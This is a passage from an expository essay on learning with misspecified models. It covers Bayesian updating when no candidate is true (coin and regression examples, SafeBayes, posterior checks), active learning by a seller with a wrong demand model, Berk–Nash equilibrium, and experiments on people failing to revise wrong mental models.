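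The same essay uses a sequence based on square numbers to show how another hypothesis can help. Suppose an agent loses 3 units on a bad day and 1 unit each time it touches the stove. If its only hypothesis about the days is that any of them may be bad, it is guaranteed to lose at most 3 units per day. In the actual world, day n is bad unless a square number greater than 1 divides n. About 61 percent of days are then bad, and the agent loses an average of 1.82 units per day from them. It could also touch the stove every day while this pattern lasts and lose only 2.82 units per day on average, which is within its guarantee.

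If we add the hypothesis that every day whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 is good, while the other days may be either, at most two thirds of days can be bad, so the guaranteed limit on losses falls to 2 units per day. The agent that touches the stove exceeds this limit by 0.82 units per day, so a low-regret agent cannot behave that way. The new hypothesis rules out the mistake without describing the whole pattern. Nobody knows how many such partial rules an agent would need in the real world, and the essay calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak".

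All these bounds also assume that the true environment satisfies at least one hypothesis in the class. A commenter on Gelb's essay questioned whether an ordinary class must leave out the truth just because it is too complex for the learner to simulate. In the commenter's example, an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both functions are NP-hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell which one it faces by asking about a network of n points that are all connected to each other. The answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. A respondent accepted the example but called such cases rare, and thought it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class that was feasible to learn and also contained an exact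 description of the universe.

Credal sets make the assumption much easier to satisfy, because a partial description can be true of a world that no program can simulate. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible payoff. More useful hypotheses can be false. If button B's chance sometimes fell to 20 percent, the hypothesis that it stays between 30 and 80 percent would be false, and its guarantee of 0.30 for B would fail. Widening the range to include 20 percent would make the hypothesis true again but lower the guarantee to 0.20.

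## A coin and a regression that no candidate model fits

Most statisticians work with models that give exact probabilities instead of ranges, and they rarely expect any of them to be exactly right. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the models. For a coin with only two candidate biases, one can calculate what the learner comes to believe and how well it predicts.

### Two biases, both wrong

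Suppose a learner thinks that a coin lands heads either 20 percent or 80 percent of the time and gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this example to build intuition for a harder case. Heads is four times as probable under the 0.8 hypothesis as under the 0.2 hypothesis, and tails is four times as probable under 0.2. The odds in favour of 0.8 are therefore

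4^(heads − tails)

If the coin is fair, the two candidates are equally wrong, yet after many tosses the learner is nearly always close to certain of one of them. This happens because the gap between heads and tails tends to grow like the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses the gap has a standard deviation of 100, and a lead of six is enough for odds of 4,096 to 1. The chance that neither side leads by at least six is about 4 percent.

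The certainty lasts only until the lead returns to zero, which it eventually does. The learner is then undecided again until one side pulls ahead. The lead returns to zero about 80 times on average in 10,000 tosses, mostly in clusters. Ziheng Yang called the effect the fair balance paradox in 2007 and conjectured that it explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

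Before the first toss, the learner's forecast is 0.5, which is exactly right for a fair coin. Once it is sure of one candidate, its forecast is 0.2 or 0.8, and it loses an extra 0.223 nats per toss on average. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural ones, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

A coin with a bias of 0.6 is closer to the 0.8 candidate than to the other. After 100 tosses there are typically about 20 more heads than tails, which puts the odds in favour of 0.8 at around a trillion to one. The forecast has then moved from 0.5 to 0.8, past the true value, and the expected excess loss has risen from 0.020 to 0.105 nats per toss. The table compares the learner's forecasts before any data with its long-run forecasts.

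| True bias | Long-run forecast | Excess loss before any data (nats per toss) | Excess loss in the long run (nats per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.368 | 0.037 |

Learning makes the forecasts worse if the true bias is between about 0.34 and 0.66, and better if it is outside that range.

The regret bound still holds, since the learner's total log loss never exceeds that of the 0.8 rule by more than one bit. But the 0.8 rule forecasts this coin poorly. A rule that always forecasts 0.5, which is not in the class, would have a total log loss about 845 nats lower than the learner's, on average, over 10,000 tosses of the 0.6 coin.

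A mixture with one third of its weight on 0.2 and two thirds on 0.8 would forecast 0.6, which is correct. Bayesian updating does not keep the weights there, because under each hypothesis the coin's bias never changes, so evidence for the better hypothesis keeps accumulating. To keep the forecast at 0.6, the learner would need a hypothesis in which the bias is drawn afresh for every toss, with those weights. That is equivalent to a coin with a bias of 0.6, which the class leaves out.

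### What the posterior settles on

The result for the 0.6 coin follows a general rule. On average, each observation changes the log odds between two candidates by the difference between their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth. For this coin, the divergence is 0.382 nats for the 0.2 hypothesis and 0.105 for the 0.8 hypothesis, so each toss adds an average of about 0.277 nats in favour of 0.8. If one candidate in a finite class is closer to the truth than all the others, the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

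Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a version of this for more general classes. Under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the nearest candidates. If several candidates tie for nearest, the posterior need not converge in any sense, as the fair coin illustrates. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

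Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to classes too large to describe with finitely many numbers, such as all smooth curves. Their results mainly require that the prior put enough probability close to the nearest candidate and that the class not be too complex, as measured by how many sets of a certain kind it takes to cover it. In one of their examples, a statistician who wants to learn an unknown curve from noisy measurements can still recover the right curve after wrongly assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution.

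Both results concern independent observations from one fixed distribution. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) allows each observation to depend on earlier ones in complicated ways, though not on anything the learner does. The main requirement is that each hypothesis's log loss per observation converge to a limit. Under further conditions on how the prior fits the data source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose divergence from the truth grows most slowly. Shalizi could not find conditions on the prior alone that guarantee this.

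Shalizi's main example is a source that tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. Each hypothesis in the class forecasts the next bit from the last k bits, for some fixed k, and never rules out either value. All of them are wrong, because after a run of more than k 1s, the last k bits don't determine whether the source is halfway through a pair. But such runs are rare when k is large, so for every hypothesis there is a better one with a larger k. The posterior keeps moving to larger k, and the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

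This learner does much better than the one with the two biases because its class contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. However, the source cannot produce the string 010, and every hypothesis gives that string a positive probability, so the learner is always wrongly certain that it can occur.

### When the nearest candidate is a poor one

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures extra log loss, but a learner may care about something else. A learner that only has to guess heads or tails does equally well with a forecast of 0.8 or 0.6, because both lead to a guess of heads. But suppose the coin's bias is 0.6 and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 70 cents. The learner declines the ticket if its forecast is 0.5, but buys it if its forecast is 0.8, expecting to gain 10 cents per ticket and losing 10 cents on average.

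Log loss also gives great influence to outcomes that a model assigns very low probability, because the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose 99 percent of an instrument's readings are close to 10, and 1 percent are recording errors close to 1,000. The nearest normal distribution has a mean of about 19.9, which describes neither group. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, Jewson (2026) notes that removing one outlier or slightly changing how the model treats extreme values can lead to very different conclusions.

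Even if the posterior settles on the right value, it can misrepresent the uncertainty about that value. A 95 percent credible interval contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. When the model is correct and reasonably well behaved, and the sample is large, the interval also contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated studies. Misspecification breaks this link because the width of the interval depends on the noise that the model assumes, while the error of the estimate depends on the actual noise.

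Suppose an analyst estimates an average from n measurements, assuming a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. With a flat prior, the 95 percent interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample average. The sample average varies twice as much as the analyst assumes, so the interval contains the true average only about 67 percent of the time. A larger sample makes the interval narrower but leaves this percentage unchanged.

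Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, found a similar problem in simulated regressions with 100 observations each. When the noise was greater for extreme values of one input, the 95 percent interval for that input's coefficient contained the true value in 68.6 percent of 1,000 data sets. The intervals were already too narrow when the noise was equal, and contained the true value about 84 percent of the time, so unequal noise explains only part of the shortfall.

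### A regression with too many easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen studied a linear regression where the model class contains an excellent candidate, and by the theorems, the posterior should eventually concentrate on it. A linear regression models an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. In the standard model, the noise has the same variance for all inputs, but in their experiment it does not.

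A fair coin decides what kind of data point comes next. Half the points are "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero. For the others, the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and the outcome is

Y = 0.1 · (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1/20. The average noise variance over all the points is therefore 1/40.

The learner does not know how many inputs matter. It considers models that use no inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to the first 50, with a prior over these models and their coefficients. One candidate uses the right four inputs with the right coefficients and assumes a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere. This candidate is the nearest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and no other candidate has a lower average squared error. Its assumed noise variance also matches its actual average squared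 error.

As a control, Grünwald and van Ommen ran the experiment without easy points, giving every point a noise variance of 1/40. Standard Bayesian inference then performed excellently, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made almost no difference.

With the easy points, the posterior put most of its probability on models with far too many inputs. The squared error was about three times the best possible until the learner had seen 100 points, and the learner underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but this took many more points when the maximum was 100 inputs than when it was 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it might never recover if the number of inputs had no limit. Their experiments suggest this but cannot prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that permanent failure of this kind can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

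The easy points harm the fit even though they lie exactly on the correct line. In a variant of the experiment, the learner fitted polynomials to outcomes whose true average was always zero. The fitted curve was correct at the easy points and far from zero almost everywhere else. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the easy points, the same method performed very well.

Other priors and non-Bayesian methods also failed. AIC and BIC, two widely used criteria for choosing models, had severe problems with these data, as did several forms of cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting. One standard prior worked quite well until the share of easy points increased. When the easy points were close to zero instead of exactly zero, the effect persisted but was smaller. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to determine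 whether real data cause similar trouble.

### How the mixture beats its best member

Each candidate assumes the same noise at every input, but a mixture of candidates can behave as if the noise varied. The spread of the mixture's forecast comes partly from the noise that the candidates assume and partly from their disagreement about the line. The candidates nearly agree when all the inputs are zero, so the forecast is narrow there and wider at other inputs, where they disagree. A mixture of complicated models with little noise can therefore imitate data that are exact at zero and noisy elsewhere.

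The imitation lowers the mixture's log loss. If a forecast is centred on the outcome, halving its standard deviation doubles the probability density there and reduces the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The mixture gets reductions of this kind at the easy points. It does worse than the best candidate at the other points because its line is wrong, but the extra loss there is smaller than the reduction at the easy points.

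Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a forecaster's total log loss is also the length of the shortest code its probabilities allow for the data. Under the learner's own prior, the mixture beats the true hypothesis by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best candidate after about 90 data points. If the prior and the model had been right, the probability of a lead that large would have been less than one in ten trillion.

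If any single candidate in this class has a log loss close to the minimum, its squared error is also close to the minimum. This is not true of mixtures, so the learner could have an excellent log loss and still predict the outcome poorly. In Dai's Busy Beaver game, a learner likewise had good log loss but poor earnings. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that someone who cares only about log loss should keep using standard Bayesian inference.

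This kind of failure can happen only when the class leaves out some mixtures of its members. The class with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, leaves out 0.5. Including every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 solves the problem for any coin in that range. The equivalent for the regression would be to allow every mixture of normal distributions as the noise, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

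### Giving the data less weight

Their repair keeps the class and changes the updating rule. A generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(H | x) is proportional to P(H) · P(x | H)^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.5, the odds for the coin become 2^(heads − tails), so 100 tosses count as much as 50 did before. In a regression with a fixed set of inputs, lowering η has the same effect on the fitted line as using a prior that pulls the coefficients more strongly towards zero, so it limits how closely a complicated model can follow the data.

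A learner cannot choose η by asking which value gives the mixture the lowest log loss. The answer tends to be close to 1, because the mixture's log loss is already very good. The SafeBayes algorithm changes the score:

1. Take a list of possible learning rates. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order and compute the generalised posterior from the points already seen.
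3. Suppose that the learner draws one candidate at random from this posterior and forecasts the next point with that candidate alone. Record the expected log loss.
4. Choose the rate with the lowest total.

Suppose the coin's two candidate biases, 0.8 and 0.2, are equally probable and the coin lands heads. The mixture forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.693 nats. A randomly drawn candidate loses 0.223 nats if it is the 0.8 rule and 1.609 if it is the 0.2 rule, for an average of 0.916. This difference between the mixture's loss and the average disappears when the posterior is concentrated on one candidate. Because SafeBayes scores the randomly drawn candidate, it penalises learning rates under which the learner does well only by mixing candidates that disagree.

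In the regression experiment, SafeBayes chose a learning rate close to 0.4 on most runs. It soon found the right number of inputs, and adding more unnecessary inputs hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many points as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, as expected, since half the points carry little information. In the control experiment, it was slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference.

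Grünwald proved in 2012 that a version of SafeBayes finds the best candidate if the probabilities that any two candidates give the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The regression models do not meet this condition, so the evidence that SafeBayes works on them is experimental. SafeBayes also cannot add a good forecast to a class that lacks one. For the coin with a bias of 0.6, the best candidate is still 0.8, and a lower fixed learning rate only delays the learner's move towards it.

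A learning rate can also correct the width of credible intervals. In the example with an assumed standard deviation of 1 and a true one of 2, a rate of 1/4 doubles the width of the interval and restores its 95 percent coverage. In practice, the analyst does not know the true standard deviation and must estimate the rate from the data.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes and three other methods of choosing the learning rate. All four gave good coverage in regressions where the noise was mildly unequal. When it was severely unequal, only one reached 95 percent coverage. That method, which Martin had developed with Nicholas Syring, resamples the data many times and adjusts the rate until the intervals have the right coverage in the resampled data. It requires a lot of computation, and nobody had formally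 proved that it works. SafeBayes gave intervals that were too narrow in the severe cases, but Grünwald and van Ommen had designed it for prediction, which Wu and Martin did not test.

### Checking the model from outside

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. If every candidate gives the data a tiny probability, these factors largely cancel, and one candidate can have a posterior close to 1. The analyst has to make a different comparison to notice that they all fit badly.

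In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Suppose a coin with a bias of 0.6 has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. The learner is almost certain that the bias is 0.8, so its simulated data sets contain about 800 heads, with a standard deviation of 13. The actual count is about 16 standard deviations below 800, which is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

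A check finds only the faults that affect the quantity it compares. In the regression with easy points, comparing the average outcome would miss the problem, but comparing the number of outcomes that are exactly zero would reveal it at once. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that anyone who looked at a plot of their data would probably have chosen another model. They say a similar fault might be harder to spot in real data, though they do not know whether such cases occur.

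The record of past forecasts can provide another check. If a learner's prior and model are right, then under certain conditions the learner should expect its posterior to concentrate quickly and stay concentrated. With the fair coin, the posterior usually looks concentrated at any moment, but it spreads out again every time the lead returns to zero. The total gap between the mixture's score and the randomly drawn candidate's then grows roughly like the square root of the number of tosses. A learner who trusted the model would expect it to grow much more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore regard SafeBayes as partly a check of the model, and it lowers the learning rate when that check fails.

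Some Bayesians have objected to checks like these because such checks are not part of Bayesian updating. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, agree that checking and revising a model fall outside the Bayesian account of how evidence confirms hypotheses, but conclude that the account is incomplete. They think good Bayesian practice is closer to proposing a model, working out its consequences and testing them against the data. They say the opposing view has at best encouraged researchers to compare models without checking them.

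Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, also rejects the idea that a check should aim to accept true models and reject false ones. Analysts already know that their model is wrong, and they can use the check to find out how it differs from the data. Those differences can suggest a hypothesis to add to the class.

Keeping a wrong model is sometimes better than revising it. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that many useful models are obviously wrong, such as language models that predict each word from only the previous three. Such a model may contain a good predictor for the task, and they designed SafeBayes to find it without requiring a better model.

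### Remedies in 2026

Jewson calls the study of these remedies "a new and fast moving field". A wrong prior usually matters less as data accumulate, at least in models with finitely many parameters, but collecting more data generally does not cure a wrong model. Much of the recent work starts from a description of the posterior that does not require any hypothesis to be true. Among all probability distributions q over the hypotheses, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimises

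(average log loss on the data under q) + D(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours hypotheses that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. An analyst who cares about something other than log loss can replace the first term with another loss. For the instrument with recording errors, this could be a loss that stops growing for very distant readings, so a reading of 1,000 has little influence on the estimate.

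Changing the loss can help when adjusting the learning rate does not. Wu and Martin studied how to find the threshold of improvement, for example in blood pressure, that best predicts whether patients say a treatment worked. When they derived the threshold from a severely misspecified model of the patients' answers, none of the four methods for choosing a learning rate gave adequate intervals. They then dropped the model and scored each threshold by the number of patients it misclassified. With this loss, Syring and Martin's method achieved 95 percent coverage at every sample size tested, while SafeBayes still gave intervals that were too narrow.

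A new loss requires choosing a learning rate again, because an arbitrary loss has no natural scale, unlike probabilities, which must sum to one. Multiplying a loss by ten does not change which hypothesis is best, but it makes the posterior much narrower. Many losses that resist outliers also use the data less efficiently than log loss if the model is correct.

One learning rate cannot, in general, correct the intervals for every parameter, because it widens or narrows the whole posterior at once. Frazier and his co-authors avoid choosing a rate by building their posterior from the slope of the log-likelihood and an estimate of how much that slope varies in the data. They prove that, under regularity conditions, its intervals have the right coverage in large samples whether or not the model is correct. In their simulations with equal noise, its coverage was about 97 percent, compared with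 about 84 percent for the ordinary posterior, and its variance was nearly four times as large.

These methods improve the intervals or change which candidate the learner settles on, but they don't add the missing hypothesis. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the problems. Flexible methods, including machine learning, can provide much larger classes of models, but these may require heavy computation and have parameters that are harder to interpret. Even a very complex model can be misspecified.

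## A seller whose prices decide what data arrive

The coin in the last section has the same bias whatever the learner believes about it. But a seller who wants to learn how sales depend on price sees demand each day only at the price charged that day. The seller's beliefs determine the price, the price determines the data, and the data change the beliefs. When a learner's choices don't affect the data, beliefs usually settle on the candidate nearest to the truth, but here the nearest candidate can change with the price.

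### Prices that never settle

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that a monopolist with a wrong model can keep changing prices forever in a market that never changes. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, explain why. The seller assumes that customers are equally sensitive to price at every level, but they are insensitive when the price is low and sensitive when it is high. The seller therefore infers from sales at the low price that customers are insensitive and raises the price, then infers the opposite from sales at the high price and lowers it again. Nyarko's seller considers a range of slopes and intercepts for the demand curve, but two demand curves and two prices are enough to produce the cycle.

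Suppose the seller thinks that average daily sales at price p are either 12 − p or 8 − p. The goods cost nothing to make, so the best price is 6 under the first curve and 4 under the second. True average sales are 15 − 2p, so both curves underestimate how much a higher price reduces sales.

| Price | Sales if 12 − p is true | Sales if 8 − p is true | Actual average sales | Nearer curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
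| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 8 − p |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 12 − p |

The best price under each curve produces data that favour the other. If sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of one unit, the average daily change in the log odds of the first curve, in nats, is

(gap between the two predictions) · (actual average sales − midpoint of the two predictions)

Sales of 3 at a price of 6 change the log odds of the first curve by 4 · (3 − 4) = −4, and sales of 7 at a price of 4 change them by 4 · (7 − 6) = 4. A seller who starts out 60 percent sure of the first curve charges 6. If sales are 3, that confidence drops to 2.7 percent. The seller then charges 4, and sales of 7 bring it back to 60 percent. Random variation makes the cycle irregular but does not end it.

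In the long run the seller charges each price about half the time and earns an average of 23 a day, although charging 4 every day would earn 28. The seller's records are enough to find the true demand curve, which is the straight line through average sales of 7 at a price of 4 and 3 at a price of 6. But none of the demand curves the seller considers has that slope.

### When a wrong curve confirms itself

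Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify every possible outcome for a learner with two models that recommend different actions. The learner uses Thompson sampling to draw a model each day and acts on it. The table applies their classification to the same two curves in three markets.

| True average sales | Data at price 6 favour | Data at price 4 favour | Long-run belief | Daily revenue at 6 | Daily revenue at 4 |
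|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 − 2p | 8 − p | 12 − p | never settles | 18 | 28 |
| 7.5 − p/2 | 12 − p | 8 − p | settles on either curve | 27 | 22 |
| 17 − 2p | 12 − p | 12 − p | settles on 12 − p | 30 | 36 |

In the second market, both curves overestimate the effect of price, and the best price under each curve produces data that favour that curve. Chance in the first few days decides which curve the seller settles on. A seller who starts undecided has an even chance of ending up at a price of 4 and losing 5 a day from then on. In the third market, the first curve fits better at both prices, so the seller becomes certain of it and charges 6, the worse price.

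Dai and colleagues prove that the learner in this pricing problem can cycle forever only if its models underestimate the effect of price and the true intercept lies in a middle range. Here that range is 14 to 16 when the true slope is 2. They expect cycling among all the candidates to become rarer with more candidates, as the learner settles on one model or moves among a few.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

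Now suppose the seller considers every curve of the form a − p, for any intercept a, and can charge any price. The slope is still wrong. At a price of 5, actual sales average 15 − 10 = 5, which fits the curve 10 − p. The best price under that curve is also 5. The seller correctly forecasts average sales at that price and so sees no reason in the data to change it, although a price of 3.75 would earn about 28 a day instead of 25.

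Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general definition of such resting points. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that an agent takes action x. Let Q(· | x) be the true distribution of outcomes after x, and Q_θ(· | x) the distribution according to model θ. The misfit of the model is

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · D( Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

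1. Every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to models with the smallest misfit under σ.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the second condition is that beliefs about outcomes are correct. Because σ weights the misfit, an action the agent never takes does not affect the misfit, and the agent's belief about that action can be badly wrong. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists in every game that meets their technical conditions, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria.

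Some problems have an equilibrium only if the agent mixes actions. In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 and 2 respectively. The true demand line is 42 − 4p, but the seller considers only lines with intercepts from 33 to 40 and downward slopes from 3 to 3.5. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3p, which predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so 10 looks better. If the seller always charges 10, every line that fits makes 2 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3)p, which predicts the same revenue at both prices.

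A wrong model can also lead to the right action. Suppose the tax on an income of z thousand is z²/200 thousand. At an income of 50 thousand, the average tax rate is 25 percent, but the rate on the next unit earned is 50 percent. Someone who assumes that tax is a fixed share of income thinks the next unit will be taxed at 25 percent, and so works too much. Someone who fits a straight line with a free intercept to the tax bills for incomes near 50 thousand is also wrong about the tax system, but gets the rate on the next unit right. Esponda and Pouzo show that this person chooses the best level of effort.

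In *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, Besbes and Zeevi (2012) found that sellers who assume linear demand and experiment a little with the price did remarkably well in a range of simulated markets where demand was not linear. A line with a free slope and intercept can match the level and slope of a curve near the current price, and whether a small price change pays depends only on those two numbers.

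*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same two conditions to AI systems. It treats an AI system as an agent that fits a world model to the data its behaviour produces and then plans with that model. The paper calls a class misspecified only if the truth is neither in the class nor a limit of its members. By that definition, Shalizi's class of forecasters with ever longer memories is not misspecified.

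### Following the frequency of past actions

A seller who alternates between two prices never settles on an action, so a theorem about convergent behaviour does not say what happens. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study the share of the time that the agent has taken each action so far. They prove that, after enough rounds, the posterior is concentrated on models with nearly the smallest misfit for those shares, whether or not the shares converge. The shares therefore determine the approximate belief, the belief determines the next action, and the action changes the shares:

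new share = old share + (1 or 0 − old share) / (t + 1)

The 1 is for the action just taken and the 0 is for the others. The steps shrink as t grows, so the path of the shares increasingly resembles the solution of a differential equation, which is easier to study than the full history of beliefs.

In the first example, an outcome is 1 with probability 3/4 after action A and 1/4 after action B. The agent thinks the action makes no difference, so it estimates a single probability. Action A wins if the outcome is 0, and B wins if it is 1. Suppose the agent has taken A in 60 of the first 100 rounds. Its estimate is then about 0.55, so it switches to B for about 20 rounds, until it has taken both actions equally often. The agent keeps switching forever, but the share of rounds in which it takes each action converges to one half, and its estimate converges to 0.5. It expects to win about half of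 its bets but wins only a quarter.

The two-curve seller behaves the same way. Charging each price half the time is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the two curves then fit the data equally well, and a seller who gives them even odds is indifferent between the prices. The seller's beliefs keep moving, but the share of time spent at each price approaches one half.

Even the share of rounds given to each action may not converge. In another of their examples there are three actions, and taking any one often enough makes the agent prefer the next, with the third leading back to the first. Equal shares would be an equilibrium, but any small departure grows, and the shares circle around that point forever. Each cycle takes several times as many rounds as the one before, because a longer record takes longer to shift. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs cannot circle like this when the models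 lie along a single line segment, each mixture of actions has one best-fitting model, and there are finitely many equilibrium models.

### A patient seller who does worse

A seller who cares about future profit will sometimes charge a price that looks poor today to learn from it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can make matters worse when every model the seller considers is wrong. In their example, the seller chooses among three prices and considers two possible demand curves. The table gives average profit relative to a baseline chosen for convenience.

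| Price | Profit under curve 1 | Profit under curve 2 | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

The high price is best under curve 1, but the actual profit at that price is closer to what curve 2 predicts, so charging it shifts the seller's beliefs toward curve 2. Likewise, the low price is best under curve 2, but charging it shifts beliefs toward curve 1. At the middle price, both curves predict the same profit, so the data cannot change the seller's beliefs. An impatient seller who is between 25 and 75 percent sure of curve 1 charges the middle price. The seller's beliefs eventually enter that range and stop changing, and the seller keeps charging the middle price, which is in fact the best one.

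A patient seller expects to learn soon which curve is true and to earn 1 from then on. But the seller never charges the middle price, switches between the other two forever and loses 1.3 on average. If one of the curves were true, a patient enough seller would be certain to end up charging the best price.

### An overconfident worker

A person who overrates their ability will often do worse than they expect and may blame outside conditions. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack modelled such a person in 2018. The person is certain that their ability is higher than it is, learns about the conditions from their results, and chooses how much effort to make based on what they learn.

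Suppose output is ability plus the product of conditions and effort, and the cost of effort is half its square, so the best effort equals conditions. True ability is 50 and conditions are 10, but the worker is sure that ability is 71. In the table, the worker keeps each level of effort long enough for its results to outweigh the earlier ones.

| Stage | Effort | Expected output | Actual output | Conditions inferred |
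|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 171 | 150 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 133.4 | 129 | 7.34 |
| 3 | 7.34 | 124.9 | 123.4 | 7.14 |
| Long run | 7 | 120 | 120 | 7 |

If effort had stayed at 10, the worker would have underestimated the conditions by 2.1. Cutting effort to 7 raises this error to 3, because the missing 21 units of ability are spread over fewer hours. At that effort, output is exactly what the worker expects, so the worker has no reason to reconsider.

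Underconfidence does less harm in this example. A worker who underrates their own ability by 21 first infers conditions of 12.1 and then works harder, which reduces the error to about 1.8.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) later proved that beliefs and actions converge in a broader group of problems, where both vary continuously and a single number can summarise the agent's beliefs.

Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who makes a similar mistake about praise and criticism. Each student performs twice, and the two scores are independent, so a student who scores below average the first time will usually improve. The instructor attributes every change to the feedback. If the instructor criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised ones get worse by the same amount. Criticism seems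 to work, so the instructor criticises some good performances too. If insincere feedback lowers the instructor's utility by twice the score's distance from average, the instructor ends up praising only about the top 19 percent of performances.

Sometimes blaming oneself and blaming circumstances fit the data equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) studies which explanation a Bayesian comes to believe when this happens and the data do not depend on the person's actions. The answer depends on how well slightly altered versions of each explanation fit. In the paper's example, the person's model allows for a penalty but not for a reward. A small reward leaves the two explanations tied for best, but the misfit from altering the explanation that blames circumstances now grows with the square of the alteration instead of its fourth power. For an alteration of 0.1,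 the square is 0.01 and the fourth power is 0.0001. However small the reward, this change can move the long-run belief from blaming circumstances to blaming oneself.

### An experiment with 200 rounds of feedback

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether people give up a wrong way of thinking when feedback contradicts it. They used a neutrally worded version of a well-known problem. A disease affects 15 percent of people, and a test gives the right result 80 percent of the time. After a positive result, the chance of disease is

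0.15 · 0.8 / (0.15 · 0.8 + 0.85 · 0.2) ≈ 41 percent

Many people answer 80 percent, ignoring how rare the disease is, and more than half of the subjects' first answers fitted this pattern. Subjects then repeated the same problem for 200 rounds. In each round they stated their beliefs and then learned the true state, and the screen showed a record of all past outcomes. On average, a subject would see about 58 positive results, of which about 24 were correct. A control group did the same task without being told the two percentages.

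| Treatment | Average belief after a positive result, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Told the percentages | 54% |
| Not told the percentages | 46% |
| Told the percentages, and told after round 1 if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Told the percentages, with feedback summarised in a table | 44% |
| Not told the percentages, with feedback summarised in a table | 41% |

The first group began at 64 percent, so it had closed less than half of the gap to the correct answer. People who knew less about the problem learned more from the same kind of feedback. The difference disappeared when the experimenters excluded subjects whose first answer ignored the rarity of the disease.

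In other treatments, subjects could fix their answer for all remaining rounds and stop looking at feedback. Only half of those who knew the percentages chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 percent of those who didn't know them. The experimenters estimate that overconfidence in the first answer and inattention to feedback contributed about equally to the failure to learn.

A single message that their answer was wrong nearly eliminated these subjects' error, so they were not like a Bayesian with a prior of zero on the truth. Their feedback was also easier to learn from than the seller's, because it did not depend on their choices. The experimenters found the same pattern in a voting problem, where subjects again did better in the long run without the misleading information.

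### Noticing that the model is wrong

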